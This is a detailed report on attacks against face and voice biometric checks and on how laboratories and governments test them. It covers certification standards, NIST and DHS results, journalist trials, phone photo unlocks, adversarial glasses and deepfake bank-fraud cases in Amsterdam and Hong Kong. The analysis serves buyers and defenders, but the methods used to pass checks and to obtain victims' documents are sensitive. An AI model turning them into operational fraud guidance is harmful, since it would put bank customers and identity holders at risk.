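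A second factor, such as a password, works in a similar way. If 18% of an attacker's samples pass the face check and he knows the password for 1% of accounts, he gets into 0.18% of accounts with one attempt at each, provided the two are independent, which they often aren't. A thief who watched Anna type her PIN and then took her phone has both, so a code texted to that phone adds very little protection.

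## Government and certification tests

A bank that wants to buy a face login can rarely run experiments like these itself, so it relies on tests by governments and independent laboratories. The testers try a range of known attacks, mostly ordinary spoofs, on products or software that companies submit. Their results are closer to daily use than most research because the companies chose the thresholds or the testers set realistic ones. But the results cover only the attacks that the testers thought of and had time to prepare.

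### How a test runs

Many government and certification tests follow ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), whose third part covers testing and reporting. That part specifies how laboratories should measure a product's resistance to attacks, while certification schemes set the pass marks.

The laboratory defines the product under test, including its hardware and software versions. It then chooses species of fake and makes several examples of each. Fakes of one species that copy the same person form a "series". Ten identical masks of Anna would be one series, and ten masks of Ben made in the same way would be another. Copying several people shows whether the method works generally, although some faces may be easier to copy than others. Testers can also try materials beforehand and keep the ones that work best. ISO/IEC recommend assuming that the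 attacker always produces the best possible fake, unless the testers have a model of how skilled attackers are.

Testers present the fakes to the product, and genuine users try it too. The number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of species (kinds of fake), so if each species needs 300 attempts, ten need 3,000. For fingerprints, the standard estimates that known materials and preparation methods give tens of thousands of species, which would take hundreds of thousands of attempts to test.

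A test can cover the spoof detector alone, the capture subsystem or the full system.

| What the laboratory tests | What it measures | Main rates |
|---|---|---|
| Spoof detector | Whether the detector recognises fakes and passes genuine users | APCER and BPCER |
| Capture subsystem | Whether the device obtains a usable sample from a fake | Attack presentation acquisition rate |
| Full system | Whether the impostor is accepted as the victim | IAPAR |

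A fake can fail in the capture subsystem without being detected as a fake, for example when the software finds no face in a glossy print. The standard has separate rates for these non-responses, because a better print might get a response and then pass.

The laboratory reports a success rate for each type of attack, or species, and uses the highest rate as the summary figure. If a detector accepts no printed photos, 1% of screen replays and 12% of masks, the summary figure is 12%, although the average is about 4%. The summary covers only attacks up to a stated level of difficulty, which the standard calls attack potential.

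### Grading the difficulty of an attack

Attack potential measures an attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. In his talk, Busch gave the example of a custom silicone mask from 2018 that cost more than $3,000. A printed photo costs almost nothing. A product that rejects the photo but accepts the mask may be good enough for a building's side entrance but unsuitable for a bank's richest customers.

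Laboratories can grade attacks with points. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a draft standard for injection attacks, adapts a method from smartcard testing. Evaluators score the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment that an attack requires, and the difficulty of getting access to the product, obtaining the victim's face or voice, and avoiding human supervision. They score devising the attack and repeating it separately, then add the two scores.

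| Total points | Level of attack |
|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | No rating |
| 10 to 19 | Basic |
| 20 to 29 | Enhanced basic |
| 30 to 39 | Moderate or substantial |
| 40 or more | High |

Suppose an expert spends 20 working days devising an attack, using public information, an ordinary computer, a picture of the victim from a social network and a product that anyone can buy. The time scores 6 points, the expertise 5 and the rest nothing. Somebody with moderate skill can then repeat the attack within a day, with no limit on tries, which adds 3 points for time and 2 for skill. The total is 16, so the attack counts as basic even though an expert needed 20 days to devise it. If the attacker had to meet the victim to get a suitable sample, devising and repeating the attack would each score another 4 points, and the total of 24 would make it enhanced basic.

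The draft treats ordinary face pictures and voice recordings as easy to obtain, so it gives them a score of zero. This makes sense for people with a public profile, but it probably underrates the difficulty of obtaining recordings of someone who has none online.

### What a clean pass means

If a product stops every attack in a test, its true failure rate may still be above zero. Suppose a fraction p of attacks would succeed in the long run and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a result is:

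p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If none of 300 attack attempts succeeds, the test rules out a success rate above about 1%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

| Attempts without a success | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 1% limit applies only to the mixture of attacks tested. If the laboratory made 50 attempts with each of six species of attack instrument, the limit for any one species is 5.8%.

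The attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes. A laboratory might test ten masks 30 times each. In the extreme case where each mask either always works or never does, the 300 attempts give only ten independent results, and the limit rises to about 26%. ISO/IEC therefore relate the uncertainty of a result to the number of fakes and people in the test, so a buyer should ask for those numbers as well as the number of attempts.

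### NIST's test of spoof-detection software

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared 82 prototype face spoof detectors from 45 developers in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023). It ran the software on stored pictures that the developers had never seen, including about 20,000 of attacks and about 21,000 of genuine faces. The developers did not know which attacks the test would include, although descriptions of all of them were already public.

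The researchers named only the attacks that several developers could detect well and kept the others secret. For each type of impersonation attack, the table gives the share that the best and tenth-placed algorithms missed when each rejected 1% of genuine pictures.

| Attack | Pictures | Best developer | Missed by the best | Missed by the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, with edges and hands usually visible | 1,417 | Four algorithms tied | 0% | 0.8% |
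| The same, cropped to hide them | 1,417 | ID R&D | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | STCON | 0% | 6% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | Cyberlink | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | Kakao Brain | 7% | 47% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | Cyberlink | 13% | 59% |

No developer did best on every type of attack. ID R&D's better algorithm detected all ordinary photos and screens and missed 2% of silicone masks, but it missed 42% of type 4 attacks and 42% of type 7 attacks. Cyberlink's algorithm did best on those two types but was not among the top ten for photos and screens. A buyer could therefore learn little about a product's resistance to the undisclosed attacks from its results on printed photos.

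Cropping the pictures made every algorithm do worse. One from Alice Biometrics missed no photos or screens in the original pictures but fell out of the top ten after cropping, when the tenth-placed algorithm missed 6%. Many detectors evidently relied on seeing the edge of the paper or the hand holding it. An attacker could keep both out of view, so the cropped results better indicate how well the detectors would work at a login.

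Ngan and colleagues also measured how many genuine pictures the algorithms rejected when set to miss fewer attacks. The best algorithm rejected 20% of genuine pictures when set to miss only 1% of type 4 attacks. The figure was 6.9% for type 1 and 1.2% for type 7.

Adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm on every type of impersonation. This is a practical defence for a service that can run several detectors. Some algorithms also did better with video than with a single picture. One STCON algorithm missed 9% of attacks in stills and 3% in video, but there were only 79 attack videos, so the difference is between about seven misses and two.

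The miss rate also depended heavily on the software's purpose. Each developer could submit one function for detecting impersonation and another for detecting people hiding their identity. On the same 619 pictures of type 4, Cyberlink's algorithm missed 13% with the first function and 63% with the second. A good result in one use is therefore weak evidence of how a developer's software will perform in another, even against the same fakes.

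The perfect scores, like any test result without errors, leave some uncertainty about the true error rate. The report gives the best result for silicone masks as "0 ± 0" because it estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test pictures, and every resample of 207 successes contains only successes. By the formula above, the true error rate could be as high as about 1.4%, or higher if many pictures showed the same mask.

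The test covers only software that judges a finished picture or video, with no depth sensor, infrared light or instructions to the user. A phone with such defences could do better. The test also does not include a matcher, so its figures are APCERs, and some of the missed fakes might not have matched their victims. If the software fails to process a picture, the test counts that picture as a detected attack. This is reasonable for security but may overstate how well failure-prone software detects attacks.

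### The Homeland Security tests

The US Department of Homeland Security tests remote identity checks at its Maryland Test Facility, using selfies taken on smartphones. An earlier round, RIVTD, tested 21 spoof detectors. Fifteen were passive, meaning that the user did not have to do anything special, and the other six were active. Two passive systems accepted no attacks, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D reveals top passive biometric PAD scores in DHS evaluation*, but one of them failed the usability threshold on all three phones in the test.

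The 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR) set a minimum threshold and a stricter goal for each measure. Its active test covered the whole capture process with real users, while its passive test ran software on samples collected earlier. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of six active systems and one of 12 passive systems met the minimum threshold for stopping attacks.

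| System | Attacks accepted (APCER) | Genuine users rejected (BPCER) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision, passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% | 2.3 seconds to run |
| Idemia Public Security, active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds per user |
| PAD-A 2, active | 0% | About 6% | Met the goal |

Paravision's and Idemia's systems met all the thresholds. PAD-A 2 stopped every attack but rejected slightly more genuine users than the 5% limit allowed. The two times in the table are not comparable because the time for the active test includes the user's actions.

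Eight of the 12 passive systems met at least the threshold for accepting genuine users, so most had a setting that was convenient but let too many attacks through. In NIST's test two years earlier, many passive algorithms had detected nearly all photos and screens. The contrast shows that a strong result on familiar fakes in stored pictures may not carry over to another official test. It doesn't show that detectors got worse, because the two tests used different fakes, phones and systems.

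The rally divided attacks into classes by difficulty. Facephi, a vendor that took part in the earlier round, lists printed photos in class A, and the most demanding attacks are in class C. The department's published results do not name vendors, so vendors can publicise only the classes in which they did well. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* repeats the company Aware's claim that its passive system blocked all class C attacks. Only one passive entry met the attack threshold, however, and it was not this system. If the claim is right, the attacks that made Aware's system miss the threshold came from classes A and B. Fakes that are harder to make are evidently not always harder to detect, so a product that stops them may still accept simpler ones.

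A separate part of the rally tested whether systems could match selfies to identity documents. Ten of 16 met all the thresholds and five met the goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the median system's false match rate was about 11 times higher for demographically similar people than for random pairs. At that ratio, a system that falsely matches one in 10,000 random pairs would accept about one similar stranger in 900. An impostor who can choose whose document to use therefore has better odds than the rate for random pairs suggests, even without using a fake.

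The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened applications for further tests in September 2026. *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) describes a second rally with tougher datasets and deepfake detection. It also reports plans to name the vendors in the third rally, which would make it much harder for them to publicize only their good results.

### Comparing certificates

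A government comparison ranks products, whereas a certificate only records that one product met a scheme's requirements. A buyer comparing two certificates has to know which part of the system each scheme tested. The FIDO Alliance's criteria, for example, use the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which measures how often the full system accepts an attacker posing as the enrolled user.

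Suppose a product's detector has an APCER of 10% and the full system has an IAPAR of 5%. If two schemes each allow up to 7%, the product fails the one that uses APCER and passes the one that uses IAPAR. Both measures are valid, but a company that sells only the detector can't promise customers an IAPAR of 5%, because they may combine the detector with a different matcher.

Commercial laboratories such as iBeta offer tests at several levels of attack difficulty. Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* describes these as a baseline and calls the Homeland Security rally the "gold standard buying guide" for remote identity checks. Paravision has an interest in that view because it supplied the best passive system in the rally. The view still has a sound basis, because a head-to-head test uses the same fakes for every product and shows how many genuine users each one rejects.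 If a certificate omits that rejection rate, the product could be achieving its security by turning away genuine customers.

### Tests for injection attacks

The official results above largely exclude injection attacks, because the ISO/IEC standard and NIST's evaluation cover only attacks at the capture device. Ngan and colleagues acknowledge that injection has become a particular concern on personal devices, where software may be unable to distinguish a virtual camera from a real one. Certification against presentation attacks therefore does not show that a service can detect whether a video came from the applicant's camera.

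Three documents address the gap, and they had reached different stages by late 2026.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CEN/TS 18099 | Published in 2024; iBeta offers tests against it | European method for testing the detection of injection attacks |
| ISO/IEC 25456 | In development, with publication planned for 2027 | International method for the same purpose |
| NIST SP 800-63-4 | Final since 2025 | Rules for US federal online services, including biometric checks |

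The ISO/IEC draft separates the way an attacker gets data into the system from the data itself, and recommends defences against both. Defences against the delivery method check for signs such as a virtual camera or a modified phone, or use cryptography to authenticate the capture device. Defences against the fake data check it for errors or prompt the user for a response that an attacker can't predict. A product with only the second kind has to recognise every good fake, much as a spoof detector does.

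The draft proposes three levels of evaluation.

| Level | Kinds of injected fake | Ways of injecting them | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | None | Self-assessment, or two to three days |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 days |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 days |

A basic evaluation involves no attacks. At the substantial level, evaluators have 25 days to test ten kinds of fake, an average of two and a half days each, including planning and writing the report. A determined attacker could spend much longer on one kind.

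A product fails if an evaluator gets one attack through, repeats it at least once, and grades it at or below the level of the evaluation. This is stricter than a scheme that tolerates a few per cent of attacks succeeding, because even an attack that rarely works can fail a product. But a product evaluated at the substantial level passes even if a high-level attack defeats it, and the evaluation report records that attack as a residual risk. The 16-point attack described earlier would fail such a product, though it might not if it also required expensive special equipment and secret information.

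Evaluators must also complete at least 300 logins by genuine users, and the draft recommends that the product reject no more than 15% of them. That limit allows up to 45 rejections in 300 logins and is three times the 5% threshold in the Homeland Security rally. Two products could both pass even if one rejects genuine users far more often than the other.

NIST SP 800-63-4, the current edition of the digital identity guidelines, limits the damage from a successful fake by banning voice comparison and requiring a physical authenticator. It also recommends checks on the sensor and the device. According to ID Tech Wire's *Data Cards*, an implementation guide from July 2026 states that face recognition must include spoof detection at the upper two of the three assurance levels for logins.

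The ban on voice comparison is stricter than any pass mark, but it applies only to services that follow the federal rules. A private bank can still authenticate customers by voice, and the NIST and Homeland Security tests would not help it choose a voice product because both cover only faces.

### Adversarial examples in official tests

None of these schemes names adversarial examples as an attack that a product must withstand. The ISO/IEC draft lists replayed videos, edited and morphed pictures, deepfakes and synthetic faces and voices among the possible injected fakes, but not inputs optimised against a matcher. At the two higher levels, evaluators must include some kinds of fake that the product's security document does not list. A laboratory could use an adversarial example, but it could also use another deepfake. The attacks that NIST disclosed all use ordinary objects, such as photos,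 screens and masks.

This omission is partly practical. A laboratory can show the same printed photo to every product, but an attack optimised against one product may fail on another for reasons unrelated to the second product's security. Testers would have to optimise a new attack for each product, or reuse an attack and accept weaker results. They would also have to decide how much access to the model to allow. The point system can record this, because it adds points for inside knowledge and for access that an outsider would not have.

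Until certification schemes test with adversarial examples, certificates and laboratory papers on such examples will cover different attacks on the same product. A product can pass every official test with no successful attacks and still accept a pattern optimised against its matcher.

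## Attempts by researchers and reporters on products in use

Reporters and consumer groups have tried to get past the face and voice logins of ordinary bank accounts and shop-bought phones. They face the same obstacles as a real impostor, including the company's own match threshold, its limit on attempts and any other questions it asks. Most of these trials are much smaller than laboratory experiments, and a failed attempt seldom gives a reporter a story to publish. Published successes therefore prove that a login can be fooled, but counting them can't establish how often that happens.

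### A twin's voice at HSBC

BBC News' *BBC reporter fools bank voice-ID security* (2017) showed that reporter Dan Simmons and his twin brother, Joe, had fooled HSBC's voice check. Dan opened an account and enrolled his voice, and Joe then phoned the bank and imitated him. Joe failed seven times and got in on the eighth try, according to Silicon UK.

HSBC also asked for a name and date of birth, which a twin knows. Computer Weekly's *HSBC voice authentication tricked by twins* reports that once Joe was in, he could see the account details and move money between accounts but not withdraw any. HSBC replied that "Voice ID is a very secure method of authenticating customers" and that twins have similar voiceprints, according to Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system*. The twins are not identical, so their voices may have differed more than that reply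 suggests.

Joe, the customer's twin, used no recording or cloned voice. Few customers have a twin, so his success is weak evidence of how other impostors would fare. The eight attempts he was allowed are more worrying, because any attacker could have used them. HSBC said afterwards that it would block callers after three failures, according to IBTimes UK's *HSBC voice recognition security system duped by customer's twin brother*.

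Joe succeeded once in eight tries, a rate of 12.5%, but with so few tries the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 41%. That range assumes that he did not improve with practice. If his chance was 12.5% on each try, he would succeed within eight tries about 66% of the time and within three about 33% of the time, so HSBC's new limit of three tries would halve the risk from an equally good mimic.

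### A cloned voice at Centrelink

In 2023, a Guardian journalist used a cloned voice to get into his own account at Centrelink, the Australian government's welfare payments service. Centrelink's voice check came from Nuance, which Microsoft owns. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reports that the journalist needed a free online tool and four minutes of audio. Kassis and Hengartner's laboratory attack needed about 15 minutes for a good clone.

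Because the account was his own, the journalist could record as much clean speech as he wanted and already knew his customer number, which callers must give along with their voice. A criminal would have to obtain both the speech and the number. The number is not a strong secret, however, because customers say it aloud on the phone and give it to staff at service centres.

Centrelink still accepts voiceprints. Services Australia's *Create your voiceprint*, updated in November 2026, says the system can detect someone who is pretending to be the customer or using a recording, but it does not mention cloned voices. The agency may have improved its detector since 2023, but the page gives no test results, so it is little evidence of an improvement.

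Voice has also become more important at Centrelink since the trial. Services Australia's *When you call* explains that callers can no longer identify themselves with a six-digit PIN, a change the agency made to protect their information. They now need a voiceprint to use the automated phone service, and those who refuse one have to prove their identity to staff on every call. Removing the PIN gives criminals one less thing to steal, and a cloned voice can't pass the voice check for a customer who has no voiceprint. But callers who want to avoid waiting for staff now have to rely on the kind of check that the journalist defeated.

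### Who still accepts a voice in 2026

The Australian Taxation Office also verifies callers by voice. Under its *Privacy notice* (2026), callers must also supply a tax file number or business number, and those who decline to enrol answer a series of questions instead. Cyber Daily lists the tax office as another user of Nuance's software, but the journalist's clone might not have worked there, because two customers of one supplier can set different thresholds.

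In Britain, Lloyds Bank was still offering Voice ID in February 2026 to people with a bank, savings or credit card account. It advertised that those who enrol won't need to remember extra security information. US federal online services cannot offer voice authentication because NIST's rules bar voice comparison.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints and that AI had "fully defeated" them, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections*. The Centrelink trial and the laboratory results are good evidence that cloned voices can defeat such checks, but not that they always do. In the ASVspoof 5 benchmark, the best systems rejected most fakes. Banks have nevertheless become more cautious, and American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*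 describes them as rethinking how far they can rely on biometrics.

AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* announced that Amazon would end support on 20 May 2026 for Voice ID, the call-centre service in Kassis and Hengartner's experiment. CX Today's *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* reports that Google has also left the voice biometrics market and that Microsoft is withdrawing. Microsoft's withdrawal matters most because it held 80% to 90% of the market when it bought Nuance in 2022. One interviewee told CX Today that Microsoft's product had not officially been on sale since July 2024, although customers still bought and used it.

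CX Today attributes these departures to voice login having always been a niche product, which many businesses avoided because of privacy laws and its cost. The departures may therefore not be an admission that cloning has defeated the technology. Whatever the cause, an organisation that keeps an ageing voice system may receive fewer updates just as voice cloning improves.

### Phones that open to a photo

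Consumer groups provide better evidence of how common failures are, because they test many phones and publish passes as well as failures. Which?, a British consumer organisation, and its Dutch counterpart, Consumentenbond, try to unlock phones with a printed photo of the owner. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* gives the British results. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) gives the recent Dutch results, and Biometric Update's *More than a third of smartphone facial biometric systems defeated with photo* gives the Dutch results from 2019.

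| Tester | Phones | Tested | Opened to a photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond | Test of 2019 | 110 | 42 (38%) |
| Consumentenbond | Tested since June 2023 and still on sale in July 2026 | 133 | 92 (69%) |
| Which? | Tested from October 2022 to early 2026 | 208 | 133 (64%) |

These figures are shares of phone models, not of attempts, so they do not give the chance that one photo will unlock one phone. The groups also choose which models to test, and they count each model equally regardless of its popularity. The recent British and Dutch samples both include the OnePlus 15 and phones from Samsung's Galaxy S25 range, so their results are not fully independent.

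Phones have not steadily become safer. The share of phones that failed the Which? tests rose from 53% in 2023 to 72% in 2024, then fell to 63% in 2025, though some of this movement may come from the mix of models. Price is a poor guide to security, since a photo unlocked the Oppo Find X9 Pro, which costs more than £1,000 according to STV News' *'Face unlock' feature can be tricked by photos on 60% of phones*. Brand is not a much better guide, since OnePlus phones resisted the photos in the Dutch test of 2019, but Which? has since unlocked several of the brand's newer models.

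The Dutch testers of 2019 printed pictures from social media and security cameras, among other sources, so a thief may not need a posed portrait. Researchers at IOActive, a company that sells security testing, photographed five volunteers in the same light as at enrolment and tried the pictures on five Android phones (Gonzalez and Moles, 2022, *Facial Recognition Research*). They allowed 20 attempts for each person on each phone. Every phone accepted a picture of at least one volunteer.

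The results seemed to vary with the volunteers' ethnicity, but five people are too few to establish a pattern. If results do vary from face to face, a phone that rejects a photo of one user may still unlock for a photo of another user. Even for the same person, a success rate of up to 14% would remain plausible after 20 failures in a row, by the formula for tests without a success.

Gonzalez and Moles also examined the software of one of the phones, the OnePlus 7 Pro, and found a spoof detector that scored each face before the phone compared it with the owner's. The phone had failed despite having this check, so a buyer could not have predicted the failure from a list of features.

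### From an open phone to a bank account

Several manufacturers told Which? that their face unlock is for convenience. Motorola recommends a PIN, password or pattern instead, and its phones require a code after a restart or four hours without use. Fairphone was reviewing the wording of its warnings. OnePlus pointed to a notice that users must read before switching on the feature, but Which? considers the notice inadequate. In an earlier Which? report, *Face recognition on new phones easily spoofed with a printed photo*, Axworthy writes that HMD, which makes Nokia phones, had found no problem when it tried printed photos itself, although the testers' photos opened two of its models.

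A thief who can unlock a phone with a photo usually still can't get into a banking app. Android sorts biometric checks into classes by how often they accept spoofs. Class 3, the strictest, accepts at most 7% of spoofs, while Class 1 accepts 20% or more. Android does not let other companies' apps use a Class 1 check to sign people in. Axworthy found that 12 British banks, including HSBC and Lloyds, accepted face login only on iPhones. The Co-operative Bank required Class 3, and NatWest ran its own liveness check.

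These barriers have limits. A check that accepted 7% of spoofs would satisfy Class 3, but an attacker with five independent tries would get past it about 30% of the time. Speight points out that a thief with an unlocked phone could read private messages and use the owner's email to reset passwords for other services. The photo might then give the thief access to a bank account without fooling the bank's own face check.

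### Ordinary cameras and depth sensors

The type of sensor explains much of why some phones were fooled and others were not. Most cheap and mid-range Android phones take an ordinary flat picture, while Apple's Face ID uses projected dots to measure depth.

| Sensor | Phones | Result with a printed photo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | Most cheap and mid-range Android phones | Many opened |
| Ordinary camera with stricter software | Google Pixel 8, 9 and 10 | Stayed locked |
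| Depth sensor | iPhones with Face ID | Stayed locked |
| Depth sensor | Honor "Pro" models | Much harder to fool |

The Pixel phones are an exception. They use an ordinary camera, but Google's software meets the Class 3 limit, so software can evidently stop a printed photo without a depth sensor. Photos unlocked phones in Samsung's Galaxy S25 range but not in the next generation, the S26.

Neither consumer group breaks down all its results by sensor, so nobody can calculate an exact failure rate for ordinary cameras from them. If the attacks never unlock phones with depth sensors, the rate for ordinary cameras must be higher than the overall rate. In the Dutch sample, every Apple and Google phone passed, so the failure rate for all other brands together was above 69%.

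Resistance to printed photos is weak evidence of resistance to masks, and depth sensing offers no protection when the face is real. In 2019, researchers from the Chinese company Tencent demonstrated a way to unlock an "unconscious" victim's iPhone with the victim's own face (MacRumors, *Researchers Demonstrated Method for Bypassing Face ID on an 'Unconscious' Victim's iPhone*, 2019). Because the face matched the enrolled one, the researchers had to defeat only the liveness check. Their method required the phone and its owner to be in the same place, which rules out most thieves but not a violent partner or a robber.

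### Adversarial glasses on retail phones

RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, tested adversarial glasses against phones sold in shops. The team computed a pattern from a photo of the phone's owner and put it on a pair of glasses, which a tester wore. Kang (2021), in *Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless*, reports that the glasses defeated 19 Android phones and about a dozen apps. An iPhone 11 that the team also tested stayed locked, according to BestHub's *RealAI Demonstrates 15‑Minute Adversarial Attack on Android Face‑Unlock Using Custom Glasses*.

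Nineteen out of 19 is much better than laboratory work on transfer would suggest. Cohen and Sharif's infrared glasses, for instance, usually failed against models they had not been designed for. The phones may have had loose thresholds or similar matchers. Or the optimisation may have contributed little, and the phones may have responded mainly to a picture of the owner's eyes.

A printed photo alone probably would not have opened as many phones. Photos opened 38% of phones in the Dutch test two years earlier, and at that rate they would have opened about seven of RealAI's 19. But apart from their adversarial pattern, glasses also have an advantage over a sheet of paper because the rest of the face is alive, moves naturally and has depth. Having someone wear an ordinary print of the owner's eyes would separate the two explanations. If that opened the phones too, the trial would be evidence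 about spoofs rather than adversarial examples.

The team enrolled the same face on every phone, so the 19 successes cover many products but only one victim. In other experiments with glasses, success varied greatly between pairs of attacker and victim. The accounts of the 19 successes also come from the press, which makes them weaker evidence than the AT3D paper, which reports unlocking phones with 3D-printed pieces.

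BestHub concludes that any device with face recognition is potentially exploitable. Its trial did not show this for the iPhone, which stayed locked, but it did not prove that the iPhone is safe either. Face ID uses infrared light, in which a pattern computed from an ordinary photo may look quite different, so an attack designed for infrared and depth might do better.

### Deepfakes against identity-check companies

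An attacker can open an account in someone else's name without stealing a phone. In 2022 Sensity, a company that sells deepfake detection, tested ten companies whose software compares a new customer's selfie with an identity document. Sensity injected deepfake video instead of showing it to a camera, so the results do not cover presentation attacks. Biometric Update's *Sensity alleges biometric onboarding providers downplaying deepfake threat* reports the results for each type of check.

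| Type of check | Products fooled |
|---|---|
| Active liveness, in which the user performs an action | 5 of 5 |
| Passive liveness | 4 of 5 |
| Identity verification | 5 of 5 |
| Complete identity check | 4 of 4 |

Thalen reports in *Deepfakes can fool biometric checks used by banks, research finds* that nine of the ten companies were highly vulnerable. According to Sensity, active checks failed because live deepfakes copy the attacker's movements. Sensity notes in *Deepfakes vs biometric KYC verification* that one picture of the victim was enough to make the fake.

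The results for complete checks are the most useful, because an attacker has to pass every stage. But a product described as "fooled" may have failed once in two tries or once in two hundred. That difference matters a lot to the owner of a single account, although a criminal who can keep opening new applications may need only one success.

Sensity had a commercial reason to report failures, since it sells a competing identity check and its account of the tests ends by inviting readers to contact the company. It did not name the ten companies, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests or find out whether the products have changed. Sensity's chief executive told Biometric Update that the companies had received the results months before publication and had played them down or dismissed them. He said they did not deny the weakness but argued that their clients would not want to pay attention to it.

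The basic finding is still plausible, because the tests came two years before the first European method for testing injection defences. Deepfakes and the defences against them have both improved since 2022, so the 18 successes in 19 product tests are a poor estimate of how today's identity checks would perform.

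## Court records, police reports and fraud counts

Criminal cases show which attacks people use to make money. They show less about why a face check failed, because a court can usually decide who committed a fraud without settling why the check failed. Police announcements come out before anyone has tested the claims in them. The best-documented case is a fraud against ABN AMRO, one of the largest Dutch banks, because it ended in a conviction.

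### Forty-seven accounts at ABN AMRO

People can open an ABN AMRO account on a phone by submitting a photo of an identity document and a selfie, and software compares the two faces. In March 2026, prosecutors told the Amsterdam district court that a man had used doctored images of his own face to pass this check and open 46 accounts in other people's names, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*.

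Some of the identity documents came from social media. Others came from people who answered an advertisement for a non-existent flat in Amsterdam on Marktplaats, a site for private sales, and sent copies of their papers when asked. iProov (2026), a company that sells face verification, describes the flat scam in a post about the case. *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, by Brightside, a company that trains staff to resist scams, also mentions older data breaches as a source.

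Brightside describes the selfies as blends of the man's features and the photo on each victim's document. To pass the matcher, a selfie only had to resemble the document photo, so the traces of his face did not help him. Face-swapping software may have left them in.

He was caught because one application combined a woman's document with a selfie in which the face was still recognisably a man's. According to Brightside, the automated check had accepted the pair, but an employee noticed the mismatch. The bank then investigated and found the other accounts. The scheme had already run for months and might have run longer if he had used only men's documents.

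The prosecution had evidence besides the pictures. iProov reports that the man was deleting the messaging app Telegram from his phone when border police stopped him. His car contained dozens of false identity documents and envelopes with debit cards and PINs for several ABN AMRO accounts. Cameras had filmed him depositing large amounts of cash in the accounts. He had also asked ChatGPT how to get around the bank's security, though Brightside notes that he made the pictures with other software.

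He told the court that he knew nothing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos at home, and that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and produced the images. When asked how the original photographs had reached his phone, he suggested they had come through links on Telegram.

The court ordered further investigation in March instead of giving a verdict. *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), a page on the Dutch news aggregator Drimble, reports that the court convicted him on 17 June, by which time the number of accounts had risen to 47, and sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. Prosecutors had asked for €6,240 in compensation for the bank. The court awarded more than €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*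 (2026). Neither sum measures the whole harm, because criminals also used the accounts to collect money from people they had phoned while posing as bank staff.

The conviction is strong evidence that altered pictures passed a large bank's face check dozens of times. The reports omit failed applications, so they can't be used to estimate how often such pictures work. The 47 approved accounts could have come from 50 applications or from 500.

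Public reports also do not specify how the man delivered the selfies, as iProov and Brightside both acknowledge, so the fraud could have been either a presentation attack or an injection attack. iProov nevertheless blames the absence of advanced liveness detection and writes that checks of the kind it sells would have flagged the selfies. That may be right, but nobody outside the bank can confirm it without knowing how he delivered the selfies and which checks the bank already ran.

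### A second arrest

On 28 October 2026, police arrested a 38-year-old man from Almere, near Amsterdam. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* reports that the Amsterdam court extended his detention by 30 days. Prosecutors suspect him of defrauding a bank, forging identity documents, obtaining personal data unlawfully and laundering money. Drimble's *OM verdenkt man van oplichting bank met behulp van deepfakes* (2026) adds that prosecutors suspect him of using deepfakes to defraud the bank.

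This is very probably the same case. Omroep Flevoland, the regional broadcaster, does not name the bank, but it reports that a co-suspect received two and a half years in prison in June, which matches the ABN AMRO sentence in length, month and court. The bank went to the police in May 2025, after an internal investigation found an account opened with a false identity document. The ABN AMRO accounts also date from 2025.

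If the cases are the same, the common account that one man fooled a bank alone may be wrong. The convicted man said another person had made the images. The arrest does not show that the 38-year-old was that person, and no court has convicted him.

The broadcaster's account also raises doubt about which picture was false. DutchNews.nl and Brightside describe altered selfies alongside real people's documents, while the bank's complaint concerned a false document. Both may be true, of different applications or of the same ones. The difference matters because a forged document calls for a better document check. Even a perfect spoof detector would pass a live applicant whose own picture is on the card.

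### Altered identity cards in Hong Kong

In April 2025, Hong Kong police arrested eight people over that kind of forgery. Police allege that the group used at least 21 identity cards that their owners had reported lost, and that it made 44 applications for bank accounts, 30 of which succeeded, according to a South China Morning Post article in AI Incident Database's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025).

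In half of the successful applications, the group used AI to merge a scammer's face with the cardholder's photo, then submitted the altered card with the scammer's selfie. In the other half, it replaced the cardholder's photo with the scammer's.

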